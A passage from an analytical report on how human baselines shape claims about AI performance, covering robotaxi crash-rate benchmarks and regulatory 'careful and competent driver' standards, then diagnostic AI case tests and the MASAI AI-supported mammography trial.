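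Model driving was therefore 18.7% of driving but only 12.3% of crashes. The odds ratio for all driving compared with model driving is 0.187 ÷ 0.123, or about 1.5. Dividing the average crash rate by this gives

2,020 ÷ 1.5 = 1,347 crashes per 100 million miles

which is 33% below average. (Both rates are high because the cameras and sensors also recorded bumps that caused no damage.)

Drunk drivers explain very little of the difference. Excluding only drivers who weren't sober lowers the rate from 2,020 to 2,010, while excluding only distracted drivers lowers it to 1,350. Drunk driving is rare, and people who agree to a camera in their car presumably do it less. Drunk driving probably matters much more for deaths than for minor crashes. Goodall applies the same 33% to injuries and deaths, which may understate how much safer careful drivers are in severe crashes.

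In the data, drivers with a child in the back seat had 673 crashes per 100 million miles, half the model driver's rate. Some of that difference may reflect when and where people drive children rather than extra care.

Waymo's researchers have criticised Goodall's method because drivers who put down their phones often find another distraction. That is a good objection to a forecast of what a phone ban would achieve, but it is weaker against a benchmark that excludes every distraction. A more serious problem is that drivers choose when to look away. If they text mostly on quiet roads, their attentive driving happens disproportionately in difficult conditions, and the model driver's crash rate will look too high.

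The benchmark is at least quick to test. Goodall calculates that a fleet could show with 95% confidence that it matches the model driver after 222,400 miles without a crash, compared with 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the average fatality rate. But a single minor crash would raise the required mileage, even if another driver caused it.

### Drivers of newer cars

Another approach is to compare the system with a safer group of real drivers. Waymo's study with Swiss Re used liability claims, which people make against a driver they hold responsible for damage or injury. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo (2024) reported these reductions:

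| Claims | Compared with all drivers | Compared with drivers of 2018–2021 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

At the claim rates for all drivers, there would have been about 78 property-damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance. Waymo had two injury claims, both still open, and about nine property-damage claims, calculated from the percentages. The same calculation gives about 64 property-damage claims and 20 injury claims for drivers of the newer vehicles. Newer vehicles therefore account for only a modest part of Waymo's advantage, even though many have automatic emergency braking and similar features.

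Two injury claims are too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely, but even the top of the 95% interval, about seven claims over the same distance, is 64% below the figure for newer vehicles.

Comparing Waymo's liability claims with those for newer human-driven cars answers the objection that Waymo is only beating old cars. Liability claims also exclude many crashes in which the driver was the victim, so they reflect blame more closely than crash counts do. But the comparison does not provide a careful-human baseline, because people also drive new cars drunk or distracted.

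### NIEON, a simulated attentive driver

Waymo has also modelled a driver who is always sober and looking at the danger. It calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo (2022) said publicly that its software had outperformed this "ideal" human. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe the test in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* and acknowledge that nobody drives like NIEON all the time.

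Simpler models give every driver a fixed reaction time. But people respond faster to a car that plainly runs a red light than to one that edges forward and might still stop. NIEON therefore treats a reaction as a change of belief:

1. The driver begins with an expectation, for instance that an oncoming car will wait before turning left.
2. The other car does something surprising, which starts the clock.
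3. Evidence builds up that the car is turning. The faster it builds, the sooner the driver responds.
4. The driver brakes hard, and may also swerve.

Waymo's researchers marked the start and end of this build-up in recordings of real drivers, then fitted a statistical model that predicts response time from the length of the build-up.

Waymo began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 that had usable records, without knowing what the work was for. Waymo then simulated its software in place of one of the original drivers in 72 crashes that suited its vehicle and service area. In some of these, the software could replace either driver, so there were 91 simulations in total.

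In 52 simulations, the software replaced the person whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. This mostly shows that it obeys traffic rules and stays in its lane. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. Three of these were rear-end collisions it could not prevent, and it avoided 20 through early, gentle adjustments. Only the remaining 16 required emergency action, and the researchers also simulated NIEON in those cases.

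| 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Estimated risk of serious injury removed | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance. The injury estimates are better evidence, because Waymo's software had the lower risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed. It usually reacted earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

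NIEON covers only the emergency. The simulated human took over at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so its results depended partly on how cautiously the software had been driving. In one case, NIEON had a slightly higher injury risk than the original driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit while the software drove at the limit. The test can't show whether a careful person would have got into the same 16 emergencies. It also excludes crashes that only software would cause, because every scenario began with a human mistake.

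### When the developer builds the reference driver

Waymo built the software, the reference driver and the simulator, and employed all four people who wrote the study. This is a weakness even if everyone was honest, because small modelling choices can decide whether the reference driver avoids a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second) meets an obstacle 45 metres ahead, and the driver brakes at 8.3 metres per second squared, the maximum in NIEON. Braking takes 24 metres. With a one-second reaction time, the car stops after 44 metres, but with 1.5 seconds it hits the obstacle at about 27 mph.

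The outside reconstructions reduce this concern, and so does simulating Waymo's software with longer than normal processing times. A regulator could reduce it further by having an independent laboratory set the reference driver's response times before seeing how the software performs.

Measured baselines can have similar problems, and a baseline of professional drivers is not always demanding. Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with human ride-hailing in San Francisco, for which researchers had calculated one crash per 15,414 miles. That is about 65 crashes per million miles, more than three times the national rate that Goodall used. Dense city streets may explain much of the difference, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objects that the study's method made ride-hailing look more dangerous than it was.

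### "Competent and careful" in UN rules

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by defining the reference driver themselves. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses a "competent and careful" human driver as the standard for which collisions a system should be able to prevent. Its guidance defines that driver using performance models.

In the first model, another car cuts in ahead. The simulated driver perceives a risk once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity. At 130 km/h, the simulated driver's car travels about 42 metres during that 1.15-second delay. If this driver would avoid the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. A second model describes a driver who anticipates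 trouble and brakes earlier and more gently. The two models can give different results on whether a given crash was preventable, though both are supposed to represent the same competent and careful driver.

The models are precise but not necessarily realistic. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, conclude that such models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them, and recommend testing the models on near-crashes. This is a sensible test because a real person avoided each collision, so a model that crashes in the same situation sets too low a standard.

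The broader UN rules on automated driving use the same phrase, and Britain's transport department expected them to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. China's new rules apply from July 2027, and The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that systems will have to match the safety of human drivers. That wording could refer to average drivers or careful ones.

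### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for the government's safety principles. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads should be safer with them than they would otherwise be. The first aim uses a careful-human baseline, and the second uses a counterfactual-deployment baseline. Robotaxis could meet the first and fail the second if, for example, they drove carefully but added traffic by drawing passengers away from trains.

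The latest guidance is a draft the Department for Transport published in June 2026. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation document, sets the minimum standard at that of careful and competent drivers. It rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined one and it could delay deployment. The draft lists ten principles, such as responding to hazards early and obeying traffic law. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS.

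The draft gives no crash rate. The department says early British fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, local collision records are unreliable in places, and crash data arrive too late to help with the first authorisations. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons to avoid using one afterwards, when the government must report each year on how safe the vehicles have been.

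The department instead plans to assess behaviour, on the assumption that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This assumption works reasonably well for people. An examiner who watches someone handle a few junctions can assume that the person also recognises a child, a puddle and a police officer. Software can handle the same junctions and still fail at something no examiner would think to check, so a behavioural test needs crash monitoring alongside it.

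The draft does say which data would count. Comparisons should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places and circumstances.

Dutch regulators are considering a more concrete definition for lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Researchers could test people who meet this definition, but it does not specify a crash rate.

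The careful-driver baseline can also apply to a single crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal by the safety engineer Philip Koopman to judge liability by what an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have done. Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligent driving as a requirement separate from rules on overall risk. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes than human drivers could therefore still be liable for hitting a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided, just as a person with a clean record can be.

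### How safe people want the cars to be

Survey respondents have set a much higher bar than the law does. Goodall summarises a study by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), who asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rate they would accept. Half of those asked about human drivers accepted 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about automated cars accepted only 0.028, about a seventh as many. Liu's team concluded that people would tolerate automated cars 75–80% safer than human drivers and broadly accept ones that were 99% safer.

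The sevenfold difference is more reliable than the percentages, because the survey gave respondents a US death rate of about 0.27 per 100 million miles, roughly a quarter of the real rate. The rate they accepted, 0.028, is 98% below the real rate but only 90% below the one they were given. It is not known how they would have answered with the correct figure.

Nees (2019) avoided tiny numbers by asking 504 Americans to rank drivers from least to most safe. Most (81%) put themselves in the safer half, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 74% of drivers. The median respondent also wanted automated cars to be about nine percentile points safer than that, so wanting a car that is "a bit safer than me" means wanting one that is safer than about 83% of drivers.

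Goodall points out that such answers are ambiguous. Someone who is safer than 40% of drivers, but believes they are safer than 70%, might ask for a car that is safer than 90%. They may want a car that really is safer than 90% of drivers, or one that is 20 percentage points above their own rank, which would be safer than 60%. Percentiles are also hard to convert into crash rates. In the filmed driving study, 3,546 people had 1,148 crashes, so at least 68% of them had none. A car that had to match the safest 1% of those drivers might never be allowed to crash.

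Based on experiments, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) also attribute extreme safety demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, and partly to a general distrust of algorithms. That belief can be true for most people, because a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate well above that of a typical driver. In the invented city, for example, sober drivers had 1 crash per million miles while the average was 1.45. But at most half of drivers can be safer than the *median* driver, so if a large majority claim to be, many of them must be wrong.

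In newer British research, participants in six workshops for the transport department gave moderate support to the legal standard of "careful and competent" driving, and were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than average. Some found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test instead. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that promising more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase support, although safety was not a priority for many respondents.

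People's survey answers may differ from what they do when a robotaxi is the most convenient way to travel. The answers can help predict a backlash, but they are poor evidence about which cars would reduce harm.

### One safety record, six bars

The choice of baseline can change whether the same cars are judged safer than human drivers. The table below recalculates two Waymo results against stricter baselines: the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes found by Teoh and colleagues, and the company's own figure of an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

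| Baseline | Its crash rate, compared with average | Waymo's police-reportable crashes | Waymo's injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | – | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Goodall's model driver | 33% lower | 52% fewer | 73% fewer |
| Driver who never causes a crash | about 56% lower | 27% fewer | 59% fewer |
| Driver with a child in the back | 67% lower | 4% fewer | 46% fewer |
| "Tolerable" in the Tianjin survey | 80% lower | 60% more | 10% fewer |
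| "Broadly acceptable" in the survey | 99% lower | 32 times as many | 18 times as many |

These conversions are rough because Goodall's ratios come from crashes of every severity, while the Tianjin survey asked about deaths. Still, Waymo's record is better than most estimates of a careful driver's, and it falls short only of safety levels that no large group of human drivers is known to achieve.

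The third row resembles one of three options that Britain's Law Commissions considered, "a human driver who does not cause a fault accident". The other two were a competent and careful driver and anything safer than average. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. On these estimates, the three options correspond to crash rates ranging from just below average to less than half the average.

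### Is a higher bar a double standard?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about transparency, over whether algorithmic decisions should have to be easier to explain than human ones. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that this demand is often a double standard, because human reasoning is also hard to inspect. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations.

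The best argument for equal treatment is that a crash hurts its victim just as much whoever was driving. Rejecting a car that is safer than the people it would replace also leads to avoidable crashes, which is the same argument made for deploying early. Goodall cites Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, who go further, arguing that cars that are safer than average for other road users should be compulsory.

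The best argument for a higher bar is that a company has more control over its failures than a driver does. Blaming drivers won't stop them from getting tired. A developer can study a known fault, estimate how often it will hurt someone and decide whether to pay for a repair before launch, and the repair benefits every car. It is therefore not unfair to expect more of developers. A bar set at the average driver would also give them little reason to keep improving once they had passed it.

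The careful-driver standard is also less of a double standard than it seems, because the law already expects people to drive carefully, even though average drivers often fall short. But enforcement is more lenient for people. A driver who texts usually keeps their licence, while a system that drove equally badly might never get one. Goodall notes that speed limiters and alcohol detectors could prevent much illegal driving, yet American law doesn't require them in new cars.

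In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about systems that are safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. On Goodall's estimate, these systems have up to 33% fewer crashes than average. Waymo's cars are well past that point, so the dispute makes little practical difference for them. If a new company's cars are 20% safer than average, a regulator could reasonably allow a limited service where it would mostly replace dangerous driving, such as late-night trips from bars, and require the company to reach the careful driver's level before expanding.

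## Medical case tests: AI compared with doctors on the same patients

Medical researchers can give the same past patient's scan or notes to both a program and a doctor, then compare each answer with what the patient turned out to have. This makes the comparison easier than in crash research, where researchers have to match roads, hours and reporting rules because a person and a robotaxi can't drive the same trip.

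Many claims that AI diagnoses better than doctors come from tests like this, which have four steps:

1. Researchers collect images or written cases from past patients.
2. They fix a reference answer for each case, such as a biopsy result, the diagnosis at discharge or the verdict of an expert panel.
3. The software and a group of doctors answer the cases without seeing the reference.
4. The researchers score both sets of answers against it.

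Both sides face identical cases, but the doctors are sitting a test, and whoever designs it has a lot of control over how well they can do. Six choices matter most:

- Specialty. A family doctor will recognise fewer rare cancers than an oncologist.
- Experience. A panel of trainees will usually score lower than a panel of consultants.
- Time. Doctors who rush through dozens of cases will miss things they would otherwise catch.
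- Help. At work, doctors look things up and ask colleagues.
- Case mix. Rare diseases lower human scores and common ones raise them.
- Working conditions. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, see how ill they look and ask them to come back next week.

### MAI-DxO and the doctors it beat

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO shows how much these choices can affect a result. In this system, one language model plays a panel of five doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge the leading diagnosis, monitor costs and check for errors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

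Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient, and the doctor or AI had to ask for everything else. A separate language model had the full file and answered questions, making up a plausible result if someone ordered a test that the original article didn't mention. Another model graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or above counted as correct because it would have led to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

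The human baseline was 21 generalist doctors from the US and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. On average, they diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly, and the best of them diagnosed 41% correctly. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% correctly.

The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source, which is an unusual restriction. Nori and colleagues had good reason for it, since the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer, but it means the 19.9% measures what generalists can do from memory. The researchers also asked the doctors to finish as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care, where a doctor would normally refer such a patient to a specialist.

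The doctors also worked alone, while the version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5% ran several simulated panels in parallel and had another panel pick the best answer. If three doctors each had an independent 20% chance of solving a case, at least one would solve it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A real group would gain less, because doctors tend to miss the same hard cases and would have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Pooling added little to the AI's score, which was 81.9% with a single panel. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or hospital teams.

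Microsoft can't claim both 85% accuracy and lower costs than doctors for the same version of its system. The most accurate version spent $7,184 per case, mostly on tests, while the doctors spent $2,963. Another version spent $2,397 per case and scored 79.9%.

The grader was OpenAI's o3, the same language model that MAI-DxO ran on, but this had little effect on the scores. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from the doctors, and disagreed with o3 on five. If all five errors had favoured the AI, they would have raised its score on its 56 diagnoses by only nine percentage points. Four of the five were correct diagnoses that o3 had marked wrong.

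### Better tools or easier cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a new version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026. The new version includes results for doctors who had references and for a second set of cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on the hard cases, while doctors scored 22% without textbooks and online references and 36% with them.

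The second set was 325 emergency-department admissions, which were more typical of hospital work. On these cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and doctors scored 46.8%, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

These figures roughly separate the effect of the doctors' tools from that of the case mix. On the hard cases, references raised the human score by 14 points, which closed a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap. The press reports don't specify whether doctors also had references for the emergency cases, which were easier. The change of cases added about 11 points if they did and about 25 if they didn't, in which case references might have raised their score further.

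The AI stayed well ahead after either change, but the ratio fell from "four times as accurate as doctors" to 2.3 times with references and 1.7 times on the emergency cases. Both studies used generalists, so neither shows how MAI-DxO compares with the specialists who would normally take over a hard case.

### Emergency patients and other panels

Another test of emergency cases gave a much higher human score. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient by chat, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. The researchers gave MIRA and two groups of doctors the same 311 past emergency cases.

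MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors and 71.1% for a separate group of four trainees and two board-certified doctors. Ferber and colleagues chose the mixed group to reflect typical staffing in German emergency departments, so it is closer to a status-quo baseline, while the board-certified group is closer to a careful-human baseline. MIRA led the board-certified group by about 10 percentage points and the mixed group by about 17.

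Every patient had one of only eight conditions, most of them common, such as appendicitis and pneumonia. That is probably the main reason these doctors did so much better than the 46.8% in Microsoft's emergency set. The simulation may still have held them back. MIRA asked for a physical examination in 97% of cases and the board-certified doctors in 88%. Doctors in a real emergency department can examine a patient without requesting it, so some of the omissions may only mean that a doctor forgot to ask.

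*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), also published in *Science*, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two hospital physicians, using the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. It compared them at triage, at the first evaluation by a doctor, and at admission. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI.

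At triage, the AI gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67% of patients, compared with 55% for the better of the two physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) also reports this comparison. The other physician scored 50%. By admission, when the record contained much more information, the AI scored 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%, which narrowed the AI's lead over the better physician from 12 percentage points to 3.

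With 76 patients, the 12-point lead at triage has a 95% interval from about 4 points worse to 27 points better. The interval would probably be narrower if it accounted for both scores coming from the same patients. The two physicians specialised in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. An emergency doctor at triage is mainly trying to rule out whatever could kill the patient in the next few hours, and a score for naming the eventual diagnosis doesn't measure that.

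The AI and the physicians both worked from text. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that clinicians normally also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A nurse had already decided which of the patient's complaints to record in that text, so the AI's score partly reflects human skill at noticing what mattered.

Several other experiments in the same study used human scores from earlier research. On a set of cases about treatment decisions, doctors had scored 34% with ordinary references and 41% with GPT-4, while the newer model alone scored more than 80%. This is a fair comparison with doctors who have no AI. It provides little evidence about whether doctors using the newer model would outscore the model alone, because the assisted doctors had a weaker one.

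The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The journal version sensibly dropped "superhuman" from the title.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) compared AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, with primary care doctors on both interviewing and diagnosis. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But every consultation took place by text chat, which suits a language model and is unfamiliar to most doctors. The format also gave doctors little chance to show how well they put patients at ease in person.

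Set side by side, the results vary mostly on the human side:

| Test | Doctors | Doctors' score | AI's score | AI's score divided by doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, hard cases, 2025 | Generalists, no references | 20% | 86% | 4.3 |
| MAI-DxO, hard cases, 2026 | Generalists, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| MAI-DxO, hard cases, 2026 | Generalists with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases, 2026 | Generalists | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |
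| MIRA, eight conditions | Mixed seniority | 71% | 88% | 1.2 |
| MIRA, eight conditions | Board-certified | 78% | 88% | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's o1, triage | Better of two physicians | 55% | 67% | 1.2 |

The AI scores range from 67% to 88%, and the human scores from 20% to 78%. The systems were tested on different cases, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a headline such as "four times better than doctors" mostly reflects the conditions under which the doctors were tested.

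### How many doctors make a baseline

A test can include hundreds of patients but only a few doctors. Ferber and colleagues report that MIRA's lead over the board-certified group was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). Their test addresses whether the result would hold for other patients like these, but not for other doctors, because four people are too few to show precisely how much doctors differ.

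Suppose that doctors' true accuracy on a set of cases has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of a panel of *k* doctors then has a standard error of

10 ÷ √*k*

however many cases each of them reads. For four doctors that is 5 points, and with so few people the 95% margin is about 16 points either way. For 21 doctors it is under 5. A ten-point lead over four doctors could therefore come from an unlucky choice of doctors, while MAI-DxO's lead over 21 could not.

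*AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which language models diagnose simulated patients, used only three physicians as its human baseline. They scored 54% ± 28.5. The best model scored 62.1% ± 3.3, which is above the physicians' average but well within their range.

Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) reviewed 82 studies of image-reading software in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals*. Only 25 had tested the software on an external sample, meaning patients from outside the data its developers built it with. Software often does worse on such patients, for instance because another hospital uses a different scanner. Only 14 of the 82 compared software and professionals on the same external sample.

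In those 14 studies, the software and the professionals were about equally accurate. The software correctly identified 87.0% of patients with disease and the professionals 86.4%. Among patients without disease, the software correctly cleared 92.5% and the professionals 90.5%.

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2020), by Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, covered 81 non-randomised studies. The median comparison group had four experts. Nine studies collected data prospectively, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts said the AI was at least comparable to clinicians.

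Later reviews, which cover language models, find that the result still depends on which doctors the AI is compared with. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI published up to mid-2024. The models were about level with non-specialists and roughly 16 percentage points behind specialists. Those models are now far out of date, so the 16-point gap is not a current estimate, but the result probably still depends on the choice of doctors.

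Realistic data are also still scarce. Bedi and colleagues (2025) examined 519 evaluations of language models in health care and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. The emergency cases in the newer studies are clearly more realistic than the data in most of those evaluations.

### When the right answer is a doctor's opinion

Each score in these tests depends on the reference answer. A biopsy or an operation can settle what a patient had, but for many conditions the reference is another doctor's judgement. Ferber and colleagues scored MIRA and the doctors against the diagnosis recorded at discharge. They acknowledge that the treating team may have known things that never reached the record, so these scores can misrepresent how well someone did. Both MIRA and the doctors scored lower on pneumonia and urinary infections, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable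 readings of an incomplete record.

A flawed reference can even reverse the ranking. Imagine scans that either show a disease or don't, and an expert panel that is right about 90% of them. A program is right about 95%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. It will agree with the panel on

(0.95 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 86% of scans

A doctor who trained in the same tradition as the panel might be right about 90% of the scans and share half of the panel's mistakes. The doctor and the panel would then disagree on the 5% of scans where only the panel is wrong and the 5% where only the doctor is wrong, so they would agree on 90%. The doctor would score four points higher than the software despite being less accurate. The bias can also favour the software, if its developers trained it on the same panel's answers and it makes the same mistakes.

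A study can avoid this problem by using a reference that doesn't come from doctors. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) did this for knee arthritis in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The additional pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grading system, which dates from the 1950s, might miss something in the knee.

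Pierson and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than the grade a radiologist gave. Black patients reported more pain on average. This racial gap shrank by 9% when the researchers compared patients with the same grade from radiologists, and by 43% when they compared patients with the same score from the algorithm.

So the X-rays contained signs of painful disease that the standard grade missed, more often in Black patients. If the researchers had used radiologists' grades as the reference, every such sign that the algorithm picked up would have counted as an error. Missing these signs can affect treatment, because doctors use severity to help decide who gets a knee replacement.

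An audit that changed only the patient's race on the file could not have found this problem, because the scale would underrate Black patients' knees even if radiologists graded each X-ray the same way regardless of the race listed. In the terms of employment discrimination law, the unfairness is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

This comparison does not show that the algorithm is fairer than radiologists. The radiologists were applying a fixed scale that was not designed to predict pain, and they might have done better if asked to predict it. The algorithm also left more than half of the gap unexplained. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) later showed that software can recognise patients' race from X-rays. An algorithm that did so could shrink the gap by learning that Black patients report more pain, without measuring anything in the knee, so researchers should also check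 that it predicts pain among patients of the same race.

### Right answers and avoided harm

Case tests can support the limited claim that a system names the right disease more often than a particular group of doctors, working under particular conditions, when both have the same written information. The evidence for that claim is strong for MAI-DxO. A bad result is also useful, since a system that can't match doctors on tidy written cases is unlikely to match them in a crowded clinic.

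These tests can't show whether patients would come to less harm, partly because the hard cases included no healthy patients. Nori and colleagues say they therefore could not measure false positives, cases where a system finds a disease that isn't there.

In an invented group of 10,000 people with headaches, ten have a dangerous illness. Doctors catch five of the ten and send 100 people without it for unnecessary scans and biopsies. An AI system catches nine and sends 1,000. On a case test made up of only the ten ill patients, the system scores 90% and the doctors 50%. In the clinic, the system finds four more ill people but sends 900 more people for unnecessary tests. If treatment helps half of those four, and one in 300 of the unnecessary tests causes serious harm, using the system instead of the doctors helps two more people and seriously harms three more.

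Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equal. A system that confuses two viruses with the same treatment loses as many marks as one that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. Microsoft's grading partly corrects for this by accepting small errors that wouldn't change treatment, but it doesn't give more weight to dangerous ones.

A doctor's wrong answer in a test is also final, while in practice it often isn't. A generalist who can't explain a patient's symptoms orders more tests or refers the patient to someone else. The AI would therefore replace that whole process, which may reach the right diagnosis a week later. Whether that delay is harmless or fatal depends on the disease. In a remote clinic with no specialist to refer to, a lone generalist is a much more realistic baseline, and MAI-DxO's advantage would probably matter more.

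A correct answer helps only if someone acts on it. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told Michigan Public that Brodeur's model was "quite accurate" but that it is still unclear how to introduce such systems in ways that improve care.

EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. This should make the case mix more realistic, because the patients will be whoever comes to the hospital, including people with nothing seriously wrong. It would also let the doctors work much more as they normally do. But if the physicians treat everyone as they would have without the software, the study will measure agreement and accuracy rather than harm. To measure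 harm, researchers have to let the software change the care of some patients and not others, as clinical trials do.

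## Clinical trials and real use: what AI replaces in medicine

In a clinical trial, researchers have to choose the option the AI system would replace before they start. They randomly assign patients to care that uses the AI or to a control group, which serves as the human baseline. The trial's protocol specifies what the control group gets, such as review by two radiologists, care from a clinician without the software, or whatever people normally do at home.

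### Not worse by more than a margin

An AI system can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than people, because it may save their time. Researchers then need to check whether patients lose anything. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance. The new method is non-inferior if the unfavourable end of the 95% interval for the difference is within that margin. A non-significant difference is not enough to show this, as in the audits of pain treatment.

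The most important example is the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, reported in full in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious findings. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial tested radiologists working with AI rather than AI alone.

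The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93.

ratio = 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88

standard error of the ratio's logarithm ≈ √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15

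This gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 1.19, close to the published 0.65 to 1.18. The margin was 20%, so the upper end had to be below 1.20. MASAI passed narrowly and would have failed with two or three more interval cancers in the AI group.

A 20% margin allows up to 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,800. Whether saving radiologists' time justifies that increase is a value judgment that can't be made from statistics alone. Margins can also accumulate across trials. If a cheaper system later passes the same test against this one, its interval cancer rate could be up to 44% higher than that of two radiologists (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), so later trials should keep the original baseline where they can.

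### What MASAI found

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates in the first row and reports that the AI group needed 44% less screen-reading work.

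The trial is strong evidence that this way of using AI finds more cancers with much less work and no more false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large or advanced (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive and did not test the differences statistically.

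The gain in sensitivity is also easy to overinterpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been

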